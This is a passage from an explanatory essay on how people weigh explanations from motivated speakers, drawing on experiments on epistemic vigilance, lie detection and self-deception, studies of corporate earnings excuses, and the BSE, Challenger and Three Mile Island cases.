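Suppose every whole number of inches is equally likely, and the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. A judge who assumes the stick was chosen at random should raise the chance that the average is above 5 from 47% to 54%. But if the contestant always reveals the longest stick, none of the other four is longer than 6 inches. The average can exceed 5 only if nearly all the sticks are close to 6, so the chance is about 3%.

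Before acting as judges, the 723 participants predicted which stick each contestant would reveal from an example set. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, such as the 6-inch stick, they rated the contestant's claim at 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The others, who expected a weaker stick, rated it at 50.1. So weak evidence counted against the claim only among people who thought the contestant would have shown a better stick if they had one. Even these people's ratings fell much less than the 3% calculation would justify, perhaps because they weren't sure that contestants always play their best stick.

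Other explanations of the weak evidence effect don't involve the speaker. For example, people may mark down any argument that falls below a minimum standard. That would also produce a drop, but it doesn't explain why the drop would depend on what people expect of the speaker. When Barnett and colleagues fitted the rival models to the data, the version that used each person's expectations did best, though its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Because they measured expectations instead of assigning them at random, the two groups could also have differed in some other way, such as how much attention they paid.

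Reading arguments this way protects a listener even from a speaker who says nothing false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, simulated listeners hearing from speakers who told only selected truths. For example, an investigator paid by a drug company might report, truthfully, that some patients improved, when most did not. Credulous listeners, who assumed the speaker meant to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy for a persuader to mislead. Vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, the investigator would have said "most", so "some" suggests that most did not. These listeners got closer to the truth even with speakers who only wanted to persuade, but they took longer to get there, which is a disadvantage where most speakers are honest.

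A speaker who expects listeners to be vigilant can adapt. Barnett and colleagues note that a speaker may avoid the strongest arguments in order to look neutral. Another tactic is to admit something unfavourable. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses a story in which a banker, over lunch, contradicts the image that the bank has always presented. A simple listener therefore trusts the banker's other claims, while a strategic listener notices that the admission works against the banker and wonders what the banker could gain that would outweigh the harm.

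The plant could admit that an alarm failed and then repeat that the leak did no harm. The neighbour has good reason to believe the admission. But it should affect her view of the leak only if a company hiding a harmful leak would be less likely to admit the failure than a company whose leak was harmless. A clever company hiding a harmful leak might be more likely to admit it, because the admission could make its denial more believable.

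### The genetic fallacy

Some philosophers would object to this attention to who is speaking. The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. An open textbook from the University of Groningen traces the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, and gives the example of calling the Volkswagen Beetle a terrible car because Hitler designed it.

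One argument against judging an idea by its origin is that how someone arrives at an idea is separate from what supports it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's version of this distinction, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was neither evidence for the structure nor, once chemists could test it, a reason to reject it.

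*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the Friesian School, accepts that cultural, psychological or historical facts may justify someone in believing a claim, but denies that they bear on whether the claim is true. The company's motive certainly can't change what the gas did. But the inspector's opinion can't change that either, and nobody thinks the neighbour should ignore it. She can't see the gas, so she has to infer what happened from what people say, and she can do that only by considering what led them to say it.

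Klement argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief's causes are sometimes logically relevant to judging it. In one kind of case, the best explanation of why people hold a belief is that it's true. If three strangers on different streets all report a smell of gas at midnight, the most likely explanation is that there was gas. Klement adds that an opponent can answer such an argument by giving another origin for the belief. For example, all three strangers might have just read the same false warning. This reply is legitimate, even though it looks like a genetic fallacy, because the original argument depended on where the reports came from.

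Religious belief is a harder case. Some researchers explain it as a by-product of a tendency to detect agents too readily, such as thinking somebody is there when leaves rustle. They often add that this leaves open whether God exists. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that they are only being polite. If people would believe in gods whether or not any existed, widespread belief is poor evidence that gods exist. However, the same tendency may also detect real agents, so how poor the evidence is depends on how often it gives false alarms. Arguments for God that don't rely on widespread belief or a feeling of presence would be unaffected.

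Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask how much a claim's origin can show. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the fallacy as drawing a conclusion from origin alone, and allows that a claim's history can be informative without settling whether the claim is true. If the neighbour has only the company's word, the company's motive removes most of her reason to believe the account. If she also has the full logs and can read them, she can mostly ignore who supplied them. But if the company chose which readings to release, its motive matters again, even if every reading is accurate.

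People can also check where their existing beliefs came from. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises people to be suspicious of any belief they got from a source they have since rejected. Suppose the wife finds out that the surgeon lied to her about testing the join. She will probably stop trusting the surgeon, but she may still believe the surgeon's earlier claim that joins often leak after a perfect operation. The lie doesn't make that claim false, but she now needs another reason to believe it, such as published leak rates.

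## How well do people detect motivated explanations in experiments?

People allow for a motive fairly sensibly when an experimenter tells them about it. They are less reliable when they have to work out for themselves whether a motive affected what someone said, and they tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance. Most of the evidence comes from separate lines of research, so it's easy to mistake skill at one task for skill at another.

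### When people know the motive

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two experiments alongside the model of advice described earlier, in which a hearer considers both a speaker's benevolence and what the speaker gains. In the first, 626 American adults imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a prescription. In the credit card version, an adviser recommends the DoubleCash card after doing "a lot of research" and supplies a sign-up link. The adviser is a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner, and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants considered all 16 combinations and rated how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be to get, and the researchers used these ratings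 as inputs to the model.

Larger bonuses made people trust the recommendation less, but the effect was smaller when they thought the adviser cared about them. The average ratings for the 16 combinations followed the model's predictions closely, as the first column of correlations shows (1 would be a perfect match). The "simple rule" in the last column subtracts the speaker's gain from their benevolence.

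| Advice about | Model, first experiment | Model, second experiment | Simple rule, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | .96 | .96 | −.59 |
| House | .94 | .96 | −.21 |
| Prescription | .99 | .96 | −.49 |

The first experiment alone can't show that people reason as the model does, because the simple rule explained individual ratings about equally well. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the hearer did well when the speaker did. The speaker and the hearer split the credit card bonus equally. The houses with high commissions were good houses whose owners urgently had to sell at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger rewards now made people trust the advice more, although the simple rule predicted that they would trust it less. A rule that added the reward would have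 fitted this experiment but not the first. People may still switch between simple rules to suit the situation, without reasoning about why the speaker gave that advice.

These experiments made the motive easy to notice. Participants saw four bonuses for the same recommendation, which may have suggested that the bonus ought to matter. In the second experiment, the researchers also explained to everyone why the two rewards went together, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand. The high correlations are between averages. Individuals matched the model less well, with a mean correlation of .60 in the first experiment and .41 in the second.

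The cases were also hypothetical and did not establish whether the card was any good. The researchers fitted some of the model's parameters to participants' answers, so the close match is better evidence that people adjust in the right direction than that they adjust by the right amount. The match is not evidence that their beliefs became more accurate.

### When people have to infer the motive

Watson and Morgan tested how people use advice in a two-player online game, described in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Player 1 looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and worked out the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. Player 2 then did the same with harder pictures that had the same answers. After a first guess, player 2 saw either a number that player 1 had sent as advice or player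 1's actual answer, which the researchers called spying. In the cooperative version, both players earned a reward if either was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more right answers earned one, so players had a reason to mislead each other, which they had to work out for themselves.

Watson and Morgan report in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* that advice was least honest in the competitive version of the experiment, where player 2 was also least influenced by player 1. Players who could choose preferred to spy, which makes sense because a rival has a reason to send bad advice but no reason to get her own answers wrong.

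But people did not use the difference very precisely. Wu and colleagues report that player 1's number had an influence of 0.34 when given as advice and 0.37 when spied, where 1 would mean adopting it completely. When player 2 could not choose which to see, spied answers had more influence than advice whatever the payoffs, so players seem to have doubted advice even when it did not come from a rival. When player 2 could choose, advice had more influence, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps the players who asked for advice were the ones who already trusted their partner.

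Noticing a motive also takes attention. The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright used the term *persuasion knowledge* for what people know about attempts to persuade them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* that customers apply this knowledge only once they suspect that a salesperson has a motive to persuade them. In their experiments, both customers and observers used this knowledge when an ulterior motive came easily to mind. When the motive was less obvious, customers, who were busy with the interaction, rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did.

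The wife is like the busy customer because, while the surgeon talks, she may be thinking about her husband's breathing and what to tell their children. The brother hears the same words repeated over the phone that evening and is in a better position to wonder why the surgeon said nothing about this particular operation.

People don't always become more sceptical when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion could make a seller seem more credible. This may be reasonable, since a customer who knows the usual tricks can also notice when a seller isn't using them.

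People can also see motives where there are none. In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999), Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad results they had produced jointly, and to guess how others would divide it. Participants overestimated how self-serving others would be, a tendency Kruger and Gilovich called *naive cynicism*. The video game players, for example, expected a teammate to claim more responsibility for what helped them win than for missed shots and lost lives, according to a course blog at Colby College.

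If the wife infers that the surgeon shaded the account to avoid blame, she is relying partly on her estimate of how often people do that, and studies of naive cynicism suggest that this estimate could be too high. But the people in these studies were dividing up housework or a game score, and most had little to lose by being fair. A surgeon who expects a lawsuit has a stronger reason to shade an account, so a level of suspicion that is too cynical for a darts player may be about right for the surgeon.

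None of these studies shows that people can tell whether a motive shaped a particular account. To test that, researchers would need accounts from people who had the same motive but differed in whether it influenced them, and would need to know which accounts it had influenced.

### Telling lies from truths

Experimenters can more easily establish whether a statement is a lie, because they can ask people to lie. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker and lasting about 52 seconds. Judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. They correctly judged 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

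This corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.24, compared with 1 for both the invented trusting and suspicious judges. Judges in the experiments called 47% of lies and 39% of truths "lies", so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. A verdict with that likelihood ratio is about as much evidence as the chemical company's own assurance that its leak was harmless.

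Bond and DePaulo note that even this small ability is a larger effect than many in social psychology, because judges' scores vary so little. But an accuracy of 54% is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular account.

Seeing the speaker helped little, if at all. Judges who had only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, those who had only sound 53%, and those who had both 54%. In experiments that directly compared written transcripts with silent video, people did better with the transcripts.

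Speakers with a strong reason to be believed looked less honest. On silent video, judges thought motivated speakers were telling the truth 47% of the time, compared with 54% for unmotivated ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who are afraid of being disbelieved look tense whether or not they are lying, so they resemble the popular image of a liar. An honest surgeon who fears a lawsuit could therefore look dishonest. Experiments that varied speakers' motivation found lies slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated, but comparisons between studies did not show this difference.

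Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo, in which those with relevant experience did no better than the rest. Scores clustered near the average, and the best, at about 75%, was no higher than the best score luck alone would produce among so many people.

People are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars and honest speakers behave so similarly, so teaching people which signs to look for won't help much. People everywhere wrongly think that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018), but Hartwig and Bond conclude in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* that people rarely rely on the wrong signs when they actually judge someone. The behaviours that made speakers seem deceptive were mostly the ones that accompanied real deception (the correlation was .59 in one analysis and .72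 in another).

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) are more optimistic. They argue that people react to lies unconsciously, and become aware of their suspicion when missing a lie would cost them more than showing distrust. The wife may be reluctant to show distrust of a surgeon who is still treating her husband, so on this view she might be slower to recognise a lie than her brother-in-law. Hartwig and Bond's finding that people's intuitions are better than their stated beliefs about liars fits with this to some extent. However, an unconscious reaction also needs something to react to, and the weakness of the signs limits that as well.

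### Do people presume that others are honest?

Judges in Bond and DePaulo's review called about 57% of statements true, although typically only half were. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this tendency with *truth-default theory*. He proposes that people normally assume others are being honest, and start to consider whether they might be lying when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction, or a warning from someone else.

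Levine argues that this usually serves people well because most statements are honest. Suppose 90 of every 100 statements someone hears are true. If she believes all 100, she is right 90 times. If she judges each one as well as the average participant in the experiments, she is right only about 60 times, because she rejects so many true statements. But the ten lies she would miss by believing everything may be the ones that matter most, and the share of honest statements may be different when a surgeon is explaining a serious complication.

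Daniel Gilbert had earlier made the stronger claim that people automatically accept a statement before they can reject it. He and his colleagues showed people invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal saying whether it was true. People who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reply that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. They cite an experiment by Hasson and colleagues in which people did not automatically accept statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father". The wife has good reason to care whether the surgeon's account is false, so Gilbert's results don't show that she must begin by believing it.

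Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could notice a reason to stop unless they were already watching for one. They compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still pay a little attention to where others are going, and more when someone behaves oddly. People would also need this background attention to notice the prompts on Levine's list, so the two views are closer than they first seem. On either view, people will probably give little scrutiny to an account that doesn't make them suspicious, and a skilled teller will try to avoid raising suspicion.

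### Evidence other than behaviour

Sperber and colleagues argue that researchers should focus less on how people spot liars and more on how they adjust their trust to the situation. Information about the situation can make people very good at detecting lies. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, devised an incentive that predicted whether a speaker would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and also saw the speakers distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. A further experiment showed that the speakers' behaviour hadn't revealed who was lying, so the judges must have been using the incentive.

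This method can catch liars, but only if liars and honest speakers have different incentives, so it wouldn't help with the ten surgeons who all feared lawsuits. In the last experiment in *Overlooking the Obvious*, people also sometimes ignored a perfect clue about the situation and relied on uninformative behaviour instead.

Facts about the event can help people tell honest speakers from dishonest ones who have the same motive. *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (Blair, Levine and Shaw, 2010) reports experiments in which some judges received background information that they could compare with what the speaker said. These judges were right about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges without the information. Some information helps more than other information. Knowing that bowel joins sometimes leak wouldn't help the wife, but knowing that surgeons test joins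 with air might lead her to ask for the result.

People also seem to catch lies this way in ordinary life. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 to describe a lie they had uncovered, most said they had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards. The study covered only lies that were discovered, so it can't show how many go undetected. But it suggests that Bond and DePaulo's 54% is a poor guide to how often lies eventually come out, because their review left out judges who knew the speaker, and the judges it included couldn't go away and check records.

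### Tellers who believe their own accounts

The speakers in the lie-detection experiments knew whether they were lying, so a surgeon who has convinced herself that the join failed by chance would count as a truth-teller, even if she is wrong.

In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and may show strain or nervousness. Someone who believes the false story avoids these problems, and others may blame her less if they discover it is false, because she was sincere.

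Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran two experiments with 688 people for *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants did a difficult reasoning task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, this half privately rated their own performance more highly than the other half did. The prospect of persuading someone therefore seems to have changed what they believed about their performance.

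To test whether the extra confidence helped participants, the researchers gave them partly random feedback. The feedback made some participants more confident than others who had performed equally well, and the more confident ones were more persuasive in the meetings.

Later experiments support parts of the same account. In *Strategically Delusional* (2020), Solda and colleagues found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their test performance more than people who did not, and looked for information likely to flatter them. The added confidence again made them more persuasive. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters shifted their beliefs about the facts towards the side they had to defend. Neither an hour of hearing arguments from both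 sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate beliefs undid the shift.

One objection is that people are so bad at spotting liars that a liar gains little by hiding the signs. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the experiments underestimate how well people detect lies, because they mostly use strangers who have little at stake and can't ask questions. Self-belief may also help by making people more confident. The feedback experiment shows that confidence is persuasive, and this would be true even if liars never looked nervous.

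It is also hard to show that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. A debater who spends fifteen minutes thinking of reasons for one side will have more of those reasons in mind afterwards, and that alone might change her view. This explanation works less well for the people who became overconfident before preparing a case, though they may already have begun rehearsing what they would say. Even if self-deception now helps people persuade others, it may not have evolved for that purpose.

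Why the surgeon is sincere matters less to the wife than the fact that sincerity is weak evidence. If the surgeon had a reason to convince herself, her honest manner shows only that she believes what she says.

### Why suspicious people still get fooled

Naive cynicism and the tendency to believe what people say seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers asked different questions. Kruger and Gilovich asked people to predict how others would divide credit and blame, while Bond and DePaulo looked at whether people would call a particular statement a lie. Someone can expect a surgeon to be biased without thinking she is lying. Calling someone a liar is also a serious accusation, and Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to make it because they excuse their own lies but treat other people's as signs of bad character.

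A person can also be highly suspicious and still be unable to tell false accounts from true ones. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges wrongly rejected more truths in the studies where they caught more lies. The studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and hardly at all in how well they could tell lies from truths. Barron and Fries's investors had similar difficulty in a different task, choosing a human's account over a completely true one 49% of the time.

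Suppose the wife's ability to detect lies is the average from the lie-detection experiments, a $d'$ of 0.24. If she is suspicious enough to reject 80% of false accounts, she will also reject about 73% of true ones.

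## Do people see through the explanations of companies and governments?

In most lie-detection experiments, people hear a stranger for less than a minute and can't check anything. Investors, by contrast, can compare a company's explanation of its results with what happened to its competitors, and they lose money if they believe a bad excuse. Researchers can also see what investors concluded, because a share price usually falls further when investors expect bad results to continue than when they expect them to pass.

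### Good managers and bad weather

Companies tend to credit good results to their managers and blame bad ones on outside causes, such as the weather or the economy. In 1983, James Bettman and Barton Weitz reported finding this pattern in companies' letters to shareholders. Gong, Hao and Wang found it again in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?* (2024), using software to analyse the section of US annual reports where managers must explain the results. The worse a company had done, the more its managers wrote about outside causes.

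Psychologists call this *self-serving attribution*, but it can come from ordinary prior beliefs rather than a wish to look good, as with the surgeon whose first thought was bad luck. Outside causes also do sometimes ruin results.

Nearly all managers gain from these explanations, so investors can't use that motive to tell which ones to believe. Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, tested whether investors use other information to decide. They read the quarterly press releases of 94 randomly chosen US firms from 1999 to 2005, covering 1,790 quarters in total. In 1,023 of these, the firm either credited itself for meeting or beating analysts' forecasts or blamed something external for missing them.

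Kimbrough and Wang judged how plausible each explanation was in two ways. Suppose an airline misses its forecast and blames the price of fuel. Other airlines buy fuel too, so if the excuse is true, many of them should also have bad news. The excuse is also more plausible if the airline's profits have usually risen and fallen with those of its industry and the wider market, which they call *commonality*. When a firm credits its own managers for a good result, the claim is more plausible if the firm's earnings don't usually follow the industry's, and if its competitors are doing badly.

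The trade magazine Accounting Today gives the average change in share price over the three days around the announcement, compared with the market as a whole, for surprises of average size:

| | Most plausible explanation | Least plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better results than expected | +4.77% | −0.79% |
| Worse results than expected | −1.42% | −5.11% |

Companies that reported good news with an implausible boast saw no rise in their share price on average, while those that gave a plausible excuse for bad news avoided most of the fall. These figures alone don't prove that investors were judging the explanations, because prices might react less to bad news in a bad year for an industry even if nobody read the excuses. But investors seem to have been right to treat the cases differently, because the plausibility measures also predicted how long the good or bad results would last.

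This is better than people did in the lie-detection experiments, but a share price combines the judgments of many traders, and large professional investors influence it more than small shareholders do. Kimbrough told Accounting Today that individual investors probably couldn't work out a firm's commonality, but could still compare the firm with its competitors.

An explanation can fail this test even if every fact in it is true. In Smith School of Business' *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014), Kimbrough gives the example of companies that blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 for poor earnings even when the attacks had not contributed. Investors knew that the attacks had happened, but they could not learn from the news whether the attacks had hurt a particular company.

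The firms that gave implausible explanations tended to be larger, with more analysts following them and more insider trading around their announcements. Kimbrough and Wang suggest that managers under pressure will try a weak excuse if there is some chance that it will work, which could explain why companies keep giving such excuses even if investors discount them.

### When an excuse carries information

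Explanations that blame outside causes can be useful to investors. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2004), in *Why Do Managers Explain Their Earnings Forecasts?*, studied 951 forecasts that companies made about their own earnings between 1993 and 1996. Managers explained 72% of them, and were more likely to do so when the news was bad. Prices moved more when a forecast came with an explanation, but only explanations that mentioned outside causes seemed to inform investors. Baginski and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that investors respond to statements they can verify. Outsiders can check an exchange rate much more easily than they can tell whether a new management strategy is working.

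However, for the same forecast, prices reacted more negatively when managers explained it. That seems to conflict with the milder falls that Kimbrough and Wang found after plausible excuses. This may be partly because the two studies looked at different announcements, and partly because some outside causes are worse news about the future than others. A storm that closed a factory for a week may not affect next year's profits, but a competitor that has started selling the same product for half the price probably will.

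Gong and colleagues tried to separate the honest part of these explanations from the rest. They predicted how much each company would blame outside causes, based on how far its results depended on its industry and the economy. They called the predicted amount credible and anything beyond it strategic. Share prices responded more strongly to results when there was more credible blame, but showed no clear response to strategic blame. Credible explanations also had less effect if the company had recently given strategic ones, possibly because investors remembered them.

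Calling the leftover part strategic is a bit unfair to some managers. If a company's only warehouse burns down, its manager has a valid outside explanation that the company's past dependence on the economy would not predict. The measure may work on average across many companies but still misclassify an honest manager with an unusual problem.

The same study suggests that a company's board may be easier to satisfy than its investors. When managers gave more strategic explanations, their pay depended less on the company's performance. This correlation doesn't show whether boards believed the excuses or wanted to protect the managers anyway and found the excuses convenient.

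### True numbers in large print

Investors did worse when managers chose what to emphasise. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreaction to Earnings*, counted the numbers, excluding dates, in the headlines of annual earnings releases for 14,749 company-years from 1998 to 2008. Most headlines announced the results without giving any numbers, but some included figures, such as earnings growth of 10%.

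Over three days, the share prices of companies in the top tenth for earnings surprises normally gained 4.3 percentage points more than those of companies in the bottom tenth. Each number in the headline, up to three, was associated with a gap 1.4 points wider, or about a third larger. Prices moved back by 2.2 points over the next sixty days. The pattern appeared only among companies with good news.

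Earnings increases were less likely to last when the headline contained numbers, which suggests that investors were not responding to a reliable sign of managers' confidence in future results. Headlines also had more numbers when insiders later sold more shares, which are worth more after a price rise. They had fewer when the chief executive was about to receive stock options, which are usually more valuable if the share price is low on the day of the award. A general wish to inform people does not easily explain both patterns.

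This evidence is correlational, and the reversal was larger than the extra gain before it. If investors had only overreacted and then corrected themselves, the two should have been about equal, so some of the reversal may have had another cause.

An investor who hears an airline blame fuel prices can check that explanation by looking at other airlines. A headline reporting a 10% rise in earnings offers no explanation to check, so the investor can only confirm that earnings rose by 10%. This is close to paltering, because the number is true but gives the misleading impression that it matters for next year. The investor could ask why the company put numbers in its headline this year when it hadn't last year. But nothing in the headline prompts that question, and as Campbell and Kirmani found with busy customers, people don't use what they know about persuasion if the motive doesn't come to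 mind.

When a government explains an event, people often have no competitor to compare it with. For example, a country usually has only one new cattle disease at a time and only one space shuttle programme. People then need another comparison, and officials may choose it for them.

### Beef and the scrapie theory

In November 1986, British government scientists identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE. John Wilesmith, a scientist at the agriculture ministry, traced it to feed that contained meat and bone meal. He reasoned that the feed had become infectious because some of the meal came from sheep with scrapie, a similar disease. People in Britain had eaten sheep from flocks with scrapie for over two hundred years without apparent harm. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef was probably safe too.

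The Independent reported that the official inquiry praised Wilesmith for finding the source in the feed, but called his scrapie theory "reasonable, but wrong" and said it had given unwarranted reassurance. The ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, so it had a motive to welcome the theory, although a scientist without that motive could also have proposed it.

British officials were less certain about BSE in private than public statements suggested. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a senior official who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of people being infected, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In 1989, an expert working party judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the judgment more often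 than the warning. In May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of cameras.

That same month, vets announced that a pet cat had died of a similar brain disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case suggested that BSE might behave differently from scrapie. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the government did not conceal such evidence, but did not tell the public that human infection now looked more likely. The government kept repeating that beef was safe to eat.

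The absence of human cases was hardly evidence that beef was safe, though it seemed reassuring at the time. Diseases of this kind can take many years to produce symptoms. If symptoms took ten years to appear, someone infected by beef in 1986 would not yet have been ill in 1990. The absence of cases by then was therefore about equally likely (a likelihood ratio close to 1) whether or not beef was dangerous.

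The account collapsed in March 1996, when the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry concluded that ministers had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and wanted to stop the public from overreacting. Its report called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that the public felt betrayed, which suggests that many people had believed it. Not everyone had, since beef sales fell in 1990 and some local authorities took British beef off school menus.

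People who doubted the government did not necessarily know better. Some had noticed the cat, but others may have distrusted ministers in general and would have doubted a true reassurance too. The most alarming predictions were also wrong. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated that deaths could eventually reach 136,000. Ministers were wrong to say that beef was safe, although the risk to any one person was small, as they had said.

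### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

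The range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might get it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

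Managers also pointed to the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, 24 successes in a row would happen about 79% of the time. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, they would be almost certain. The record therefore favoured management's figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.27, which made it barely stronger evidence than the chemical company's assurance that its leak was harmless. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on management's.

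Those 24 flights also included several on which hot gas had burned into O-rings or leaked past them. Officials noted that the erosion on one earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In a test, the ring had not failed until someone cut it three times as deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

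The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had shown the worst leakage past the O-rings. NASA officials objected that a launch at 75°F had also had a leak, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Both sides were looking mainly at flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, and the pattern became much clearer:

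| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

People tend to overlook these flights for the same reason they overlook the 7 in Wason's card task. Both the engineers and the managers already had the information needed to make this table.

Feynman gives two possible reasons for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they weren't communicating with their own engineers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued for something closer to the second. On her account, people at NASA and Thiokol came to treat O-ring damage as normal because they had accepted a little more of it each time and nothing terrible had happened.

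Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk, so the division was not simply between honest engineers and self-serving managers. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated the chance of a main engine failure on the shuttle at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. A consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. The rules for certifying these engines had also become looser. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that had broken completely, a definition under which, Feynman notes, no engine had ever failed.

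Feynman wrote after the accident, when it was easy to see which warnings mattered, but the records of earlier rockets and the damage to O-rings were available beforehand. He also found things to praise. He judged the checking of the shuttle's flight software to be of the highest quality, because a separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would and treated any error as serious. NASA therefore had better grounds for confidence in the software than in the boosters, though it vouched for both.

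### Three Mile Island

BSE and Challenger are famous because the reassurances turned out to be wrong. Governments rarely hold an inquiry when something an official called safe turns out to be safe, so a list of well-known cases makes reassurance look less reliable than it is.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and one reactor lost cooling water and overheated. The company that ran the plant at first told state officials that everything was under control. That afternoon, the lieutenant governor told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. Years later, engineers found that about half the reactor's core had melted.

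People nearby therefore had good reason to doubt the next reassurance, that hardly any radiation had reached them, but it was largely right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that about two million people received an average dose of 1 millirem above the natural background. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and the natural background in the area is about 100 to 125 millirem a year. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that any extra cancers from the accident would be too few to detect, and that the main effect on health was mental distress.

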